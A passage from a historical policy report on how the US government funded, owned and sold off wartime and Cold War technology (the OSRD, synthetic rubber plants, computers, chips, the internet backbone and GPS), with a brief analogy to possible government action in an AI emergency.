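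Contractors were supposed to make neither a profit nor a loss. The OSRD reimbursed their direct costs and added a sum for overhead, commonly 50 percent of the payroll for a university and 100 percent for a company. It signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth roughly half a billion dollars in all. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received the most, about $117 million, largely for radar. The California Institute of Technology received about $83 million, and Harvard and Columbia about $30 million each. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, was the largest industrial contractor, with about $17 million.

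The OSRD had two standard patent clauses. The "long form" let the contractor keep title to its inventions and gave the government a royalty-free license to use them for defense. This was the usual clause, because companies that had spent years on a subject did not want to lose their rights by accepting a government contract. Under the "short form", the OSRD's director decided who would own any patent, which in practice let the government take title. The OSRD used this form for atomic research and most medical research, where private patents seemed more likely to cause trouble.

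Bush wanted the OSRD to close when the war ended, and it shut down completely at the end of 1947. The government kept the licenses, the reports, the equipment it had paid for and the patents it held under the short form. Universities and companies kept their laboratories, most of the people and many of the patents.

The money seems to have had a lasting effect on where Americans invented things. Gross and Sampat tested this in another paper, *America, Jump-started*, which ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) summarizes. They compared patent counts across pairs of one county and one technology, such as electronics in one Massachusetts county. Patenting grew faster after the war in pairs that had received a lot of OSRD money than in pairs that had received little or none, and the effect lasted into the 1970s.

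The OSRD may have chosen the best laboratories, which would have pulled ahead anyway, so Gross and Sampat compare each pair with its own record before the war. The favored places were not yet growing faster than the others then. The effect of the wartime money is harder to separate from that of later military funding, because the armed forces often gave their Cold War contracts to the same places. Still, the OSRD, a temporary agency that owned no laboratories, probably helped determine where the postwar electronics industry grew.

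### The rubber shortage

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of the American supply of natural rubber. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field 2025) argues that many officials had foreseen this and that the government could have done much more to prepare. As early as 1930 an army major, Dwight Eisenhower, had recommended subsidizing 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but nothing came of it. The government's stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,152 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), less than the 781,259 long tons the country had used in 1941.

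Field puts much of the blame on Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. In September 1940 Roosevelt's defense advisers wanted to build synthetic rubber plants with a capacity of about 100,000 tons a year. Jones thought the proposal reckless and asked what $25 million would buy instead. He canceled the program in February 1941, then offered the four big tire companies one small demonstration plant each. That October a fire destroyed at least 15,000 tons of the government's rubber, and Jones reportedly said it was a good thing the rubber was insured.

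Jones's caution was expensive in hindsight, though it made sense for a banker and Roosevelt shared some of it. The synthetic plants made about three billion pounds of rubber during the war. The same weight of natural rubber would have cost about $600 million at the prewar price of 20 cents a pound, plus perhaps $180 million for storage. That total is not much more than the synthetic plants cost to build, and they then cost about $2 million a day to run.

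### Company patents and government plants

The main wartime rubber, GR-S (for "government rubber-styrene"), was a German invention made from the chemicals butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired rights to the process through a long partnership with the German chemical company IG Farben. The two companies divided their joint patents in September 1939, and Standard took the U.S. rights. The American tire companies Goodrich and Goodyear had their own synthetic rubbers, but Standard claimed that its patents covered those too.

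These claims could have held up production for years. On December 19, 1941, less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor, the companies agreed to share their patents and technical information on GR-S. Similar agreements on butadiene and styrene followed in February and March 1942. *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), the economist Robert Solo's study for a Senate subcommittee, explains how the companies were paid. Nobody collected royalties on GR-S, because Standard contributed its patents and the government had seized IG Farben's. For butadiene the government paid a fixed royalty, most of which went to four oil companies.

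The government paid about $700 million for 51 plants. The Rubber Reserve Company, a subsidiary of Jones's agency, oversaw them and hired tire, oil and chemical companies to design, build and run them. These companies recovered their costs and earned a fixed fee, much as DuPont did at Hanford. The government had paid for the plants from the start, so this was not a seizure, although an industry veteran quoted in ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) recalled that the government "took control of around 51 plants" in 1943.

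The table gives the output of GR-S. The figures from 1942 onward come from pslc.ws, a website that teaches polymer science.

| Year | GR-S produced (long tons) |
|---|---|
| 1941 | about 230 |
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

By 1945 the plants were making almost as much rubber as the whole country had used in 1941. Solo still considers the program a failure by its own standards, though popular accounts treat it as a triumph of wartime cooperation. The critical year was supposed to be 1943, when the Allies expected to invade France. The program aimed to make 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all types that year but made only 217,235. The Allies then postponed the invasion to 1944, partly for other reasons, which gave the plants an extra year.

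The main bottleneck was butadiene. Standard and the other oil companies wanted to make it from petroleum, which would give them a market for refinery by-products after the war. But the petroleum plants needed the same materials and equipment as high-octane aviation fuel production, and their processes were mostly new. Making butadiene from alcohol was simpler. Alcohol plants supplied more than four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943 and nearly two-thirds in 1944, and some ran at twice their rated capacity.

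Officials had added alcohol to the plan only in the spring of 1942, under pressure from a Senate committee. Jones later told investigators from the Rubber Survey Committee, which Roosevelt had appointed under the financier Bernard Baruch, that he had not known rubber could be made from alcohol. The committee's report harshly criticized the program's management and recommended 140,000 tons of extra GR-S capacity, but advised against further changes to the plans. Solo's explanation is that the government "did not plan; it bargained". It had no technical staff able to judge the companies' proposals, so the publicly owned industry was built to their design.

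### Why nobody bought the plants in 1946

The government wanted to sell the plants as soon as the war ended. In 1946 an interagency committee divided them into the efficient plants, which it hoped to sell as a group, and the rest, which it would sell for whatever it could get. Buyers scrapped many of the less efficient plants or used them for other products. DuPont bought the plant that made neoprene, an oil-resistant rubber, and chemical companies bought four of the five styrene plants because styrene had other uses. Hardly anyone wanted to buy the main GR-S and butadiene plants.

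Natural rubber was coming back from Asia and was still better for some purposes, such as large truck tires. Anyone buying one of the government's plants in 1946 would have been betting that synthetic rubber could compete in peacetime. In the Rubber Act of 1948, Congress declared that a free and competitive private industry would best serve national security, but it also wanted to keep enough capacity for another emergency. In January 1950 President Truman endorsed a plan to sell the plants, with limits on how much any company could buy and easier terms for small firms. The Korean War began that June, and the government kept the plants.

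State ownership also had drawbacks by then. The operators earned the same fee whether or not they improved their methods, and the sharing agreements required them to give competitors their research results. The agreements ended between 1946 and 1952, partly because the companies wanted to build up private patents before a sale of the plants. By 1952 the government had spent $40.9 million on rubber research, much of it in search of a full substitute for natural rubber. Goodrich, Firestone and Goodyear eventually made one, apparently through research the government had neither planned nor funded, and the Department of Justice sued Goodrich over the patent.

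Morris (2017), in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, also judges the research a failure and concludes that competition is better at producing innovation. That conclusion seems too general, because the OSRD succeeded even though its contractors made no profit either. But the OSRD's contractors were working on urgent military problems and could usually keep their patents. The rubber companies had less to gain from a discovery in the government program than from one they made privately.

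### The sale of 1953 to 1955

President Eisenhower signed the Rubber Producing Facilities Disposal Act in August 1953. The US Code's *Disposal of Government-Owned Rubber-Producing Facilities* (2014) reproduces its rules. A three-member commission had to advertise the plants and accept proposals for at least six months, then negotiate for at least seven more. Bidders had to deposit 2.5 percent of their offer, up to $250,000 per plant. A buyer could borrow up to 75 percent of the price from the government for up to ten years, at 3 percent interest or more.

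The commission had to start negotiations from the highest serious bid, but it could accept a lower one if that served the law's other aims, such as a competitive industry, a fair share of the rubber for small businesses and "full fair value" for the government. Bidders did not need experience making rubber. The attorney general had to check the proposed sales against antitrust law, and either house of Congress could reject them within 60 days. Congress also ruled out a piecemeal sale by requiring the plants sold to have a combined capacity of at least 500,000 tons of general-purpose rubber a year, plus 43,000 tons of butyl, a type used for inner tubes.

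The commission advertised the plants in November 1953. By the following May, 35 prospective buyers had submitted 56 proposals and 19 alternatives, but most plants drew very little competition. Every GR-S plant except the one in Los Angeles attracted a single bid, from the company or companies already running it. Only Standard and its affiliates bid for the butyl plants. The butadiene plants drew more competition because chemical companies saw other uses for butadiene, but oil companies generally did not bid against one another.

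Solo suspects that patents kept outsiders away. The operators had built their own processes into the government's plants, and before the sale they warned that any new owner would have to pay for using them. Standard listed 163 patents on butyl rubber alone. The commission sent bidders a large collection of patent agreements but would not say what they meant. Solo also suggests, without direct evidence, that the tire companies may have agreed not to compete. But each already had a plant it knew well, so it may have had no reason to bid for another.

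On January 24, 1955, the commission recommended selling plants with a capacity of 689,600 tons of GR-S and 90,000 tons of butyl, well above the minimums. Neither house rejected the sales, and the buyers took over that spring. Congress passed separate laws for three leftover plants, in Texas, West Virginia and Kentucky.

Each contract included a ten-year national security clause. The buyer had to be able to resume rubber production, at that plant or an equivalent one, within 180 days of a government request. Shortages of labor or materials could extend the deadline indefinitely. Solo points out that such shortages are most likely in a war, which is when the government would need the clause. The commission relied more on the growing civilian market to keep the plants open, and Solo thinks it was probably right to do so.

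### What the public got back

The 1955 sales brought in roughly $300 million, less than half of what the original plants had cost to build. The comparison is a little unfair, because the government had already sold some plants and the rest were more than ten years old. The commission maintained that the prices covered almost all of the estimated replacement cost, after allowing for wear and obsolescence. Most of the GR-S plants had only one bidder, so it is hard to know whether a more open sale would have raised more. In 1957, Firestone bought the government's rubber laboratory in Akron, Ohio, in a sealed-bid auction for about $760,000, compared with the little over $2 million it had cost to build.

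The government also earned money from selling rubber, and Solo writes that the business eventually became profitable. The public may therefore have recovered much more of its investment than it got from selling the plants. But the plants were wartime insurance, so a better test is whether the same protection could have cost less. Stockpiling rubber early would probably have been cheaper, but by the spring of 1942 it was too late for that, and paying for the plants was clearly better than running out of rubber.

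Canada dealt with the same problem differently. Its government had built a synthetic rubber plant at Sarnia, Ontario, and had also hired private companies to run it during the war. When it found no buyer afterwards, it turned the plant into a state-owned company, Polymer Corporation, with an independent board and freedom to compete. By 1951 Polymer was running all its own facilities. It developed specialty products and paid dividends to the Canadian treasury. Solo doubts that one such company would have suited the whole American industry, because it would have had a monopoly, but thinks the approach could have worked for part of the industry.

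### New capacity and seized companies

By the definition used here, neither the OSRD nor the rubber program was a state takeover. The government seized IG Farben's patents, but they belonged to an enemy company. It did not nationalize Standard Oil or the tire makers, even though the country could not have fought a long war without rubber. In 1941 the country had almost no general-purpose synthetic rubber industry to seize. The companies had the knowledge and the staff, and they were willing to work for a fee once the government took on the financial risk. Seizing them would have added a legal fight without producing rubber any sooner.

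How the government acquired the plants also affected how long it kept them. The navy returned the radio stations it had seized about 16 months after the end of the First World War, because their owners wanted them back. The rubber plants had no previous owners, so the government had to find buyers. For years there were none, and it kept the plants for ten years after the emergency ended.

Forecasts of what the US government would do in an AI emergency should therefore treat two outcomes separately. In one, the government builds or pays for large computing centers and hires AI companies to run them. In the other, it takes over the companies. The rubber program is a precedent only for the first, and it suggests that government-built computing centers could stay in public hands long after the emergency had passed.

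## Military customers, private owners: computers and semiconductors

The US government owned factories in its rubber program because it had paid to build them. In computing and semiconductors, it paid mostly for research and finished products, and companies owned most of the factories. Both industries depended heavily on military money in their early years, but the government never nationalized a company in either.

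### ENIAC and the dispute over patents

In August 1942 John Mauchly, who taught at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed an electronic calculator for the army's artillery tables. Both the university and the army's Ballistic Research Laboratory ignored the idea. The army accepted a second version in the spring of 1943 and signed a contract within six weeks. Kenneth Flamm's *Military Roots* (1988), a history of the first computers, suggests that the army changed its mind because it needed a new supplier. The cash-register company NCR had been working on an electronic calculator for the army, but at the end of 1942 the navy took over NCR's electronics laboratory for codebreaking, despite the army's protests.

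ENIAC contained almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, cost nearly $800,000 and was ready for testing in November 1945, too late for the war. Mauchly and the chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, resisted pressure to give up their patent rights. In early 1946 the university pressed them to sign away the rights to a successor, EDVAC, and that spring they resigned and started their own company.

The Manhattan Project had made its scientists assign their atomic inventions to the government. The army could have tried to control the design of the early computer EDVAC too, but its patent lawyers ruled that a widely circulated report by the mathematician John von Neumann had already put the main ideas in the public domain, so any company could use them. The ENIAC patents lasted until a court overturned them in 1973.

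Eckert and Mauchly's company was always short of money. Northrop Aircraft paid it a fixed $100,000 for a computer that cost $278,000 to build, and it lost several government contracts because of trouble over a security clearance in 1948. The British jet-engine company Power Jets had been in a similar position, and the state bought it. Eckert and Mauchly found a private buyer in 1950, the office-machine maker Remington Rand. The Census Bureau had agreed to buy their UNIVAC computer, and 46 were eventually sold.

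### The codebreakers' company

The navy offered its wartime codebreaking engineers civil service jobs to keep them, but they refused. It then asked NCR to keep building codebreaking machines, but NCR preferred its profitable office equipment. Two reserve officers suggested forming a private company instead. Seventeen companies declined to invest before a backer with navy connections agreed. The new firm, Engineering Research Associates (ERA), was not legally eligible for large government contracts, so the navy bent the rules and awarded work without competition to ERA and a sister company.

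Forty of the 51 people in ERA's founding technical group came from the navy's codebreaking unit in Washington. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of federal support for computing, says the navy in effect privatized its wartime cryptography organization. ERA delivered a general-purpose computer to the navy in December 1950 and a year later got permission to sell a commercial version. Flamm cites an estimate that ERA made 80 percent, by value, of the computers sold in the United States through 1952. Remington Rand bought ERA too.

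The government also built computers itself. In 1950 the National Bureau of Standards completed SEAC, the first stored-program computer in regular use in the United States, for about $188,000. In 1953 the bureau angered the new Eisenhower administration by finding that a commercial battery additive was worthless. The commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, complained that the bureau ignored "the play of the marketplace", and he moved its military-funded programs elsewhere. Its budget fell by about half. The National Academy of Sciences later upheld the battery tests, but the bureau's computer work never recovered. By then private companies were selling computers, so the armed forces had less need for the government to build them.

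### Colossus

Britain's Colossus was a state project throughout. Engineers from the Post Office and a government radar laboratory built it to break encrypted German teleprinter messages. It began operating in 1943, two years before ENIAC, and ten improved versions were running by the end of the war. The British government owned them all and kept them secret until the 1970s, so no company could develop a product from them.

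The US Navy kept its codebreaking machines secret, but in October 1945 participants at a meeting at the army's Ballistic Research Laboratory proposed declassifying ENIAC's workings once the machine was running. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) attributes this openness to the armed forces' belief that they would need a large industry to develop and use computers. The army and navy also helped pay for von Neumann's computer at Princeton, whose design was so widely available that engineers built unofficial copies in Sweden, Israel, Australia and Moscow.

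Secrecy gave the British state complete control of Colossus but not of computing. Cambridge University's EDSAC, one of Britain's first postwar computers, followed the published EDVAC design, and private firms such as Ferranti soon entered the business. Colossus was a specialized machine, so publishing its design might not have given Britain much of a lead.

### IBM and the air-defense system

According to *Computing the American Way*, IBM, Burroughs, NCR and Remington Rand, which came to dominate American computing, all had roots in the office-machine boom of the late nineteenth century. They had factories, sales staff and business customers, which Eckert and Mauchly lacked. At first, though, IBM's managers saw no commercial market for computers.

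Military demand helped change their minds. During the Korean War, Thomas Watson Jr., the son of IBM's president, persuaded his father that the government and its contractors needed about 20 large computers. IBM developed the machine, the 701, with its own money and built 19. IBM's Washington office promised to sell the government 50 of a smaller model, the 650, which was a fifth of the expected total. IBM eventually sold 1,800 of them.

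The largest military order was for SAGE, a network of radars and computers for tracking Soviet bombers and directing the defense against them. A laboratory at MIT designed the system, and IBM built 56 computers for it, earning more than $500 million. At the peak, between 7,000 and 8,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE. They gained experience with fast magnetic memory and with computers that responded to events as they happened, and IBM used some of that experience in the airline reservation system it sold from 1964. MIT licensed the memory technology to IBM's competitors as well. SAGE was out of date by the time its last center opened in 1963, because the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles.

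Estimates of how much the government funded early computing depend on what they measure. Flamm estimates that federal spending on computer research was $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950. Mowery cites another Flamm estimate, that federal money paid for 59 percent of computer research at seven large companies between 1949 and 1959. The National Research Council puts the government's share of all computer funding before 1960 at about three-quarters. About 80 organizations made computers in the United States in the 1950s, and for most of them the armed forces or defense contractors paid for the first machine.

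This dependence faded within a few years. Federal contracts still covered about 35 percent of IBM's research in 1963, but by 1966 the government had no more than a tenth of the computers in use in the country.

### The transistor and the 1956 decree

Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in late 1947 while looking for better telephone equipment. Its managers worried that the armed forces would classify the invention and restrict civilian use. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND study of the chip industry, reports that they told the military only a week before the public announcement. They could do this because Bell had developed the transistor without government money. The armed forces did not ask for secrecy. They began paying for some of Bell's transistor research and helped spread the results, for example by distributing 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a 1951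 conference.

The Department of Justice sued AT&T for antitrust violations in 1949. AT&T settled in 1956 by agreeing to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications and to license its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates. In return, it asked licensees for access to their patents. IBM accepted generous licensing terms in a separate antitrust settlement the same year.

In 1920 the navy encouraged companies to share their radio patents, which led to RCA's monopoly. The 1956 decree opened the leading company's patents to every competitor and kept that company out of the wider market. The decree was probably the government's most forceful intervention in the early semiconductor industry, and it made a monopoly, public or private, less likely.

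### Missiles and the first integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. The armed forces badly wanted smaller and more reliable electronics, but the programs they funded did not produce the chip. The army spent $26 million on one approach, mainly at RCA, while the navy and air force pursued others. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit in 1958 without government funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture it.

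The government was quick to buy chips, while IBM, the industry's largest private customer, decided not to use them in its next computers. In 1962 NASA chose chips for the guidance computer of the Apollo moon program, and soon afterwards the air force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The table, based on Slomovic's figures, shows government and other purchases of American chips in the following years, in millions of dollars. The split is an estimate up to 1964.

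| Year | Government share | Government purchases | Other customers' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

A different series, cited by Mowery, puts the government's share at only 55 percent in 1965, so the exact pace of the decline is uncertain. In that series, the share falls to 20 percent in 1974 and 10 percent in 1978.

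The government's share fell even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold in six years, because other customers went from buying almost nothing to buying $197 million worth of chips in 1968. Military orders helped create that civilian market by lowering costs. Each doubling of the total number of devices made cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent, so after ten doublings a device would cost 3 to 11 percent as much to make. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many components had once cost more than $100, and that industrial buyers could now get some circuits for a dollar.

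In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government research money had led to about $100 million in total research spending. As a Fairchild executive, he had reason to stress companies' contributions, but Kilby's work also supports the view that the prospect of military sales mattered more than research grants. In a count based on who controlled each technology at its origin, the integrated circuit would be classed as a private invention, even though the government bought the entire output in 1962.

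### Why buying was enough

Owning a chip company would have given the armed forces little that they could not already buy. They set the specifications, paid high prices for early models and made payments as work progressed. Their main worry was that a supplier might fail or fall behind, leaving a missile without parts, so they required a second source, another American company that could make an identical chip. The original supplier had to share its designs and enough manufacturing knowledge for the second company to do this.

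Second sources made nationalization less useful, because no single company could hold up a weapons program. They also helped new companies, since a small firm with a good design could win a military contract if a larger one agreed to be its backup supplier. In 1959 new firms received 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. European defense ministries mostly gave their money to established suppliers.

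The government would also have had trouble choosing which company to own. Its miniaturization programs had backed the wrong designs, and the leading suppliers changed quickly. Much of a company's value was in its engineers, who could leave, as the navy had learned when its codebreakers turned down government jobs. A government could control the supply of bomb material by owning the uranium enrichment plants, but if it had owned Texas Instruments, Fairchild could still have made chips.

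The armed forces had once been the chip industry's best customer, but by the time the technology had matured, most chips went to civilian customers and the armed forces found it hard to get companies' attention. In 1980 the Department of Defense started a program to develop very fast military chips, which it expected to take six years and cost a little over $200 million. The program took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its goals. Intel, a leading chip company, stayed out, partly because security rules might have limited its commercial sales.

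A preference for private business also played a part, as the fate of the Bureau of Standards' computer program shows. Countries with weaker computer industries were more willing to own computer companies. Britain took a minority stake in its main computer company, ICL, in 1968, and France nationalized the computer maker Bull in 1982. Both governments were trying to help a national producer survive competition from IBM.

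### The fear of losing the industry to Japan

The US government became more involved in the 1980s, when Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop its producers from selling chips below cost in the United States. Slomovic reports that American computer makers then faced severe shortages, while higher prices made the Japanese producers more profitable. American chipmakers blamed the shortages on the delay in reaching an agreement.

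That October the Japanese company Fujitsu agreed to buy most of Fairchild. The secretaries of commerce and defense opposed the sale because the military depended on American chips, although Fairchild already belonged to a foreign-controlled company, Schlumberger. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987, and an American competitor, National Semiconductor, bought Fairchild instead. As with the radio alternator in 1919, officials used informal pressure to keep a technology in American private hands. In 1988 Congress gave the president formal power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

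In 1987 fourteen American companies with more than 80 percent of the country's chipmaking capacity formed a research consortium, SEMATECH. The Department of Defense contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, because military orders alone could no longer sustain an American chip industry. The members had planned to share manufacturing methods but were unwilling to reveal them to competitors, so SEMATECH switched to helping chipmakers work with their equipment suppliers. Federal funding had ended by 1997.

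American companies regained market share in the early 1990s, but Mowery attributes much of this to the decline of Japanese producers and the growth of South Korean and Taiwanese ones, which bought American equipment. The government had supported the industry for about a decade without acquiring any of it.

### The CHIPS Act and the Intel stake

By the 2020s Taiwan made most of the world's most advanced chips, and American officials feared that China might cut off the supply. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in incentives for building and expanding factories in the United States. That October the Department of Commerce began requiring licenses for exports to China of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The government was now a small customer, but it could still restrict where American companies sold their best products.

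On August 22, 2025, Intel, one of the largest recipients of CHIPS Act money, agreed to give the government shares in return for grants it had already won but not yet received. Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. In exchange, the government dropped its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the resulting profits.

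The agreement gave the government no board seat and no special right to information, and with limited exceptions the government must vote as Intel's board recommends. The government can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. This discourages Intel from selling the foundry but does not prevent a sale.

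Court documents made public in November 2026 show how the government got these terms. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes WIRED's reporting on a lawsuit that Intel shareholder Richard Paisner brought against the company's board and the Department of Commerce. In early August 2025, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. Later that month, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to think of the proposal as a negotiation. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but warned of unpredictable consequences. He also advised Intel to consider the value of the administration's support, including with customers.

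In its minutes, the board described the proposed terms as unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later. Paisner calls it extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. They have asked the court to dismiss the case, and a judge is due to hear it on December 10, 2026. Morales (2026), in *Lawsuit reveals Trump’s alleged strong-arming of Intel*, compares the episode with the president's more recent role in reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

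The Intel stake is not a takeover by the definition used here, because Intel's board still runs the company and the shares give the government almost no power over it. But the documents show that the government could put heavy pressure on Intel before it owned any shares. It controlled billions of dollars that Intel was counting on, and the president had publicly attacked the chief executive. A chipmaker that did not need federal money would have found it easier to refuse.

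## State systems opened to others: the internet, GPS and space launch

Private companies owned most of the American computer and chip industries from early on. The internet, GPS and space launch, by contrast, began as government systems, and the government later opened each in a different way. Private companies now run the internet. The government still owns and runs GPS but lets anyone use it. In space launch, the government stopped running most of its own rockets and became a customer, mainly of SpaceX.

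### Looking for an owner for ARPANET

ARPANET connected four sites by December 1969. It used packet switching, which breaks messages into small blocks and passes them along a chain of switching computers, so that many users can share the same lines. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for the network, and a Massachusetts company, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), built the switches.

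By 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the program at ARPA, was looking for someone to take over ARPANET. ARPA had no legal authority to operate a communications network, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*, and a 1972 directive limited the agency to research and development. Saving money was a minor concern, since ARPANET had cost about $10 million in four years, a little over 1 percent of ARPA's spending.

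AT&T was the obvious candidate because ARPANET already ran over its lines. Accounts differ on what ARPA offered. Roberts wrote in 1978, in a sentence quoted in eagle!wdr's Usenet post *What if?* (1981), that ARPA had asked AT&T to take over part of the network and sell a public service, and that AT&T had declined. Much later, in remarks quoted in Vice's *Remember That Time AT&T Almost Bought the Internet*, he described an official offer of the whole network, more or less as a gift. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, recalls only an invitation to take part in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways* (2019). Cerf did not work at ARPA at the time, so Roberts's earlier and more modest version is probably the closest to what happened.

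AT&T's reasons are also uncertain. In the email discussion that Cerf joined, the media scholar Fenwick McKelvey cited notes from a 1970 panel that recorded a privacy objection. The objection was that a telephone company was responsible for the security of whatever it carried, but ARPANET's switches were on other organizations' premises, where outsiders could access the data. Roberts heard that Bell Laboratories had found the network incompatible with AT&T's plans.

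BBN did not want to run ARPANET either, but it set up a subsidiary, Telenet, to sell a similar service to the public. Roberts left ARPA in 1972 to become Telenet's president. The telephone company GTE bought Telenet in 1979 for about $58 million. The technology had therefore reached the market while the government still controlled the original network.

Consultants recommended in 1974 that a consortium take over ARPANET, with rules to stop a few companies from dominating it. By then government agencies, mostly military, had 20 of the 46 nodes, up from one in 1971, and this growth made it harder to transfer the network to private owners. In July 1975 the Defense Department gave the network to its own Defense Communications Agency.

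### The military network splits off

Military offices wanted a secure and reliable network, while researchers wanted one they could experiment on. In *DoD Network Newsletter No. 23*, Colonel Heidi Heiden (1983), who managed the Defense Department's data network, announced a separate military network called MILNET. Heiden's reasons were that military computers needed better protection and that ARPANET should go back to being a small experimental network.

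The split took place on October 4, 1983. Heiden entered a command in BBN's control room, and the switches split into separate networks within minutes, according to *Fortieth Anniversary of an Internet Milestone and Our Founder Was There!* (2023) by NetForecast, whose founder was one of the engineers present. Separating the physical lines took longer. Gateways called mail bridges passed all email between the two networks but allowed other traffic only for approved military computers.

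The bridges worked only for computers with a complete version of TCP/IP, the common rules that let separate networks exchange data. The Defense Communications Agency's *DDN Newsletter No. 27* (1983) warned that there would be no exemptions. This gave holdouts a strong reason to adopt the rules the internet still runs on. The split also let universities, and eventually businesses, join the research side without gaining free access to military machines.

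### The science foundation's backbone

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds research, built the network that replaced ARPANET. The network's first backbone, the long-distance links that join smaller networks, connected six supercomputer centers. In 1987 the NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster one with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The number of connected networks grew from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995, according to Frazer's *NSFNET*, the project's final report.

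The NSF allowed only research and education traffic on the backbone. This became a problem for the regional networks connected to it, which needed paying customers. Merit, the network in Michigan, linked 30 universities, for example, but to connect Ford for ordinary business, it might have had to build a second network just for the company.

In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a nonprofit company, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), to run the backbone. ANS started a commercial subsidiary the next year. Two young internet providers, PSI and AlterNet, complained that the NSF was competing with them unfairly, and many academics feared higher prices and worse service. Congress and the NSF's inspector general questioned the arrangement.

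Steve Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, thought the agency should stop supporting a service once people could buy it as a commodity. The NSF published a draft plan in 1992 and received 240 pages of comments. Under the final plan, it would close its general backbone and help set up four exchange points where commercial networks could pass traffic to one another. It would also give the regional networks money to buy service from commercial providers, and phase out that money over four years. The NSF kept a smaller, very fast network for its supercomputer centers, and MCI ran that network under an NSF award.

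None of the regional networks met the original deadline of October 31, 1994. According to *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996), one missed it by a day and others by months, partly because they were reluctant to leave a service that worked. Most eventually moved to MCI or Sprint. The NSF shut the backbone down on April 30, 1995.

The National Science Foundation's *NSFNET Backbone Decommissioned* (1995) describes this as privatizing the backbone's functions. That is more accurate than saying the government sold the internet, because the NSF had hardly anything to sell. ANS already ran the network on IBM's equipment and MCI's lines, and other companies had built their own networks. The NSF could stop paying for its backbone once its users could switch to other networks, whereas the government needed ten years after the Second World War to find buyers for its synthetic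 rubber plants.

### The last check on domain names

The US government kept the power to approve changes to the internet's root zone file for another 21 years. This master list contains every top-level domain, such as .com or .fr, and directs computers to the servers responsible for each one. From 1998 a Californian nonprofit, ICANN, coordinated the list under a government contract, and the company Verisign maintained the file. Verisign needed approval for every change from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department.

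Other governments disliked this arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role if the internet's users and operators could agree on a replacement that no government controlled. Opponents in the United States sued to keep the contract, but a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene (Strickling 2016, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*). The contract expired on October 1, 2016.

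The practical effect was small. The only technical change was the end of the approval step, and ICANN and Verisign had tested the new procedure for 90 days beforehand, as NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) explains. The US government is still a member of ICANN's advisory committee of governments and still administers .gov and .mil.

### GPS was open to civilians from the start

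The Defense Department approved GPS in 1973, and the air force launched the first test satellite on February 22, 1978. Each satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock. A receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites.

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack* (Speakes, 1983) announced that President Reagan would make GPS available to civilian aircraft when it became operational in 1988. *The Global Positioning System* (National Research Council, 1995) shows that the system's designers had planned for civilian users from the beginning. Reagan was publicly promising part of that plan, although people often describe the announcement as the decision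 that opened a secret military system to the public.

The armed forces had a separate, encoded service that was meant to be more accurate than the civilian one. In tests, though, the civilian service was much more accurate than expected, and officials worried that enemies would use it to aim weapons. From 1990 the Defense Department therefore deliberately degraded the civilian signal, mainly by adding small timing errors, a practice called Selective Availability. An error of 100 billionths of a second changes the apparent distance to a satellite by about 30 meters. Lopez, writing for FlightGlobal, puts civilian accuracy at about 100 meters with the degradation and 10 meters or better without it.

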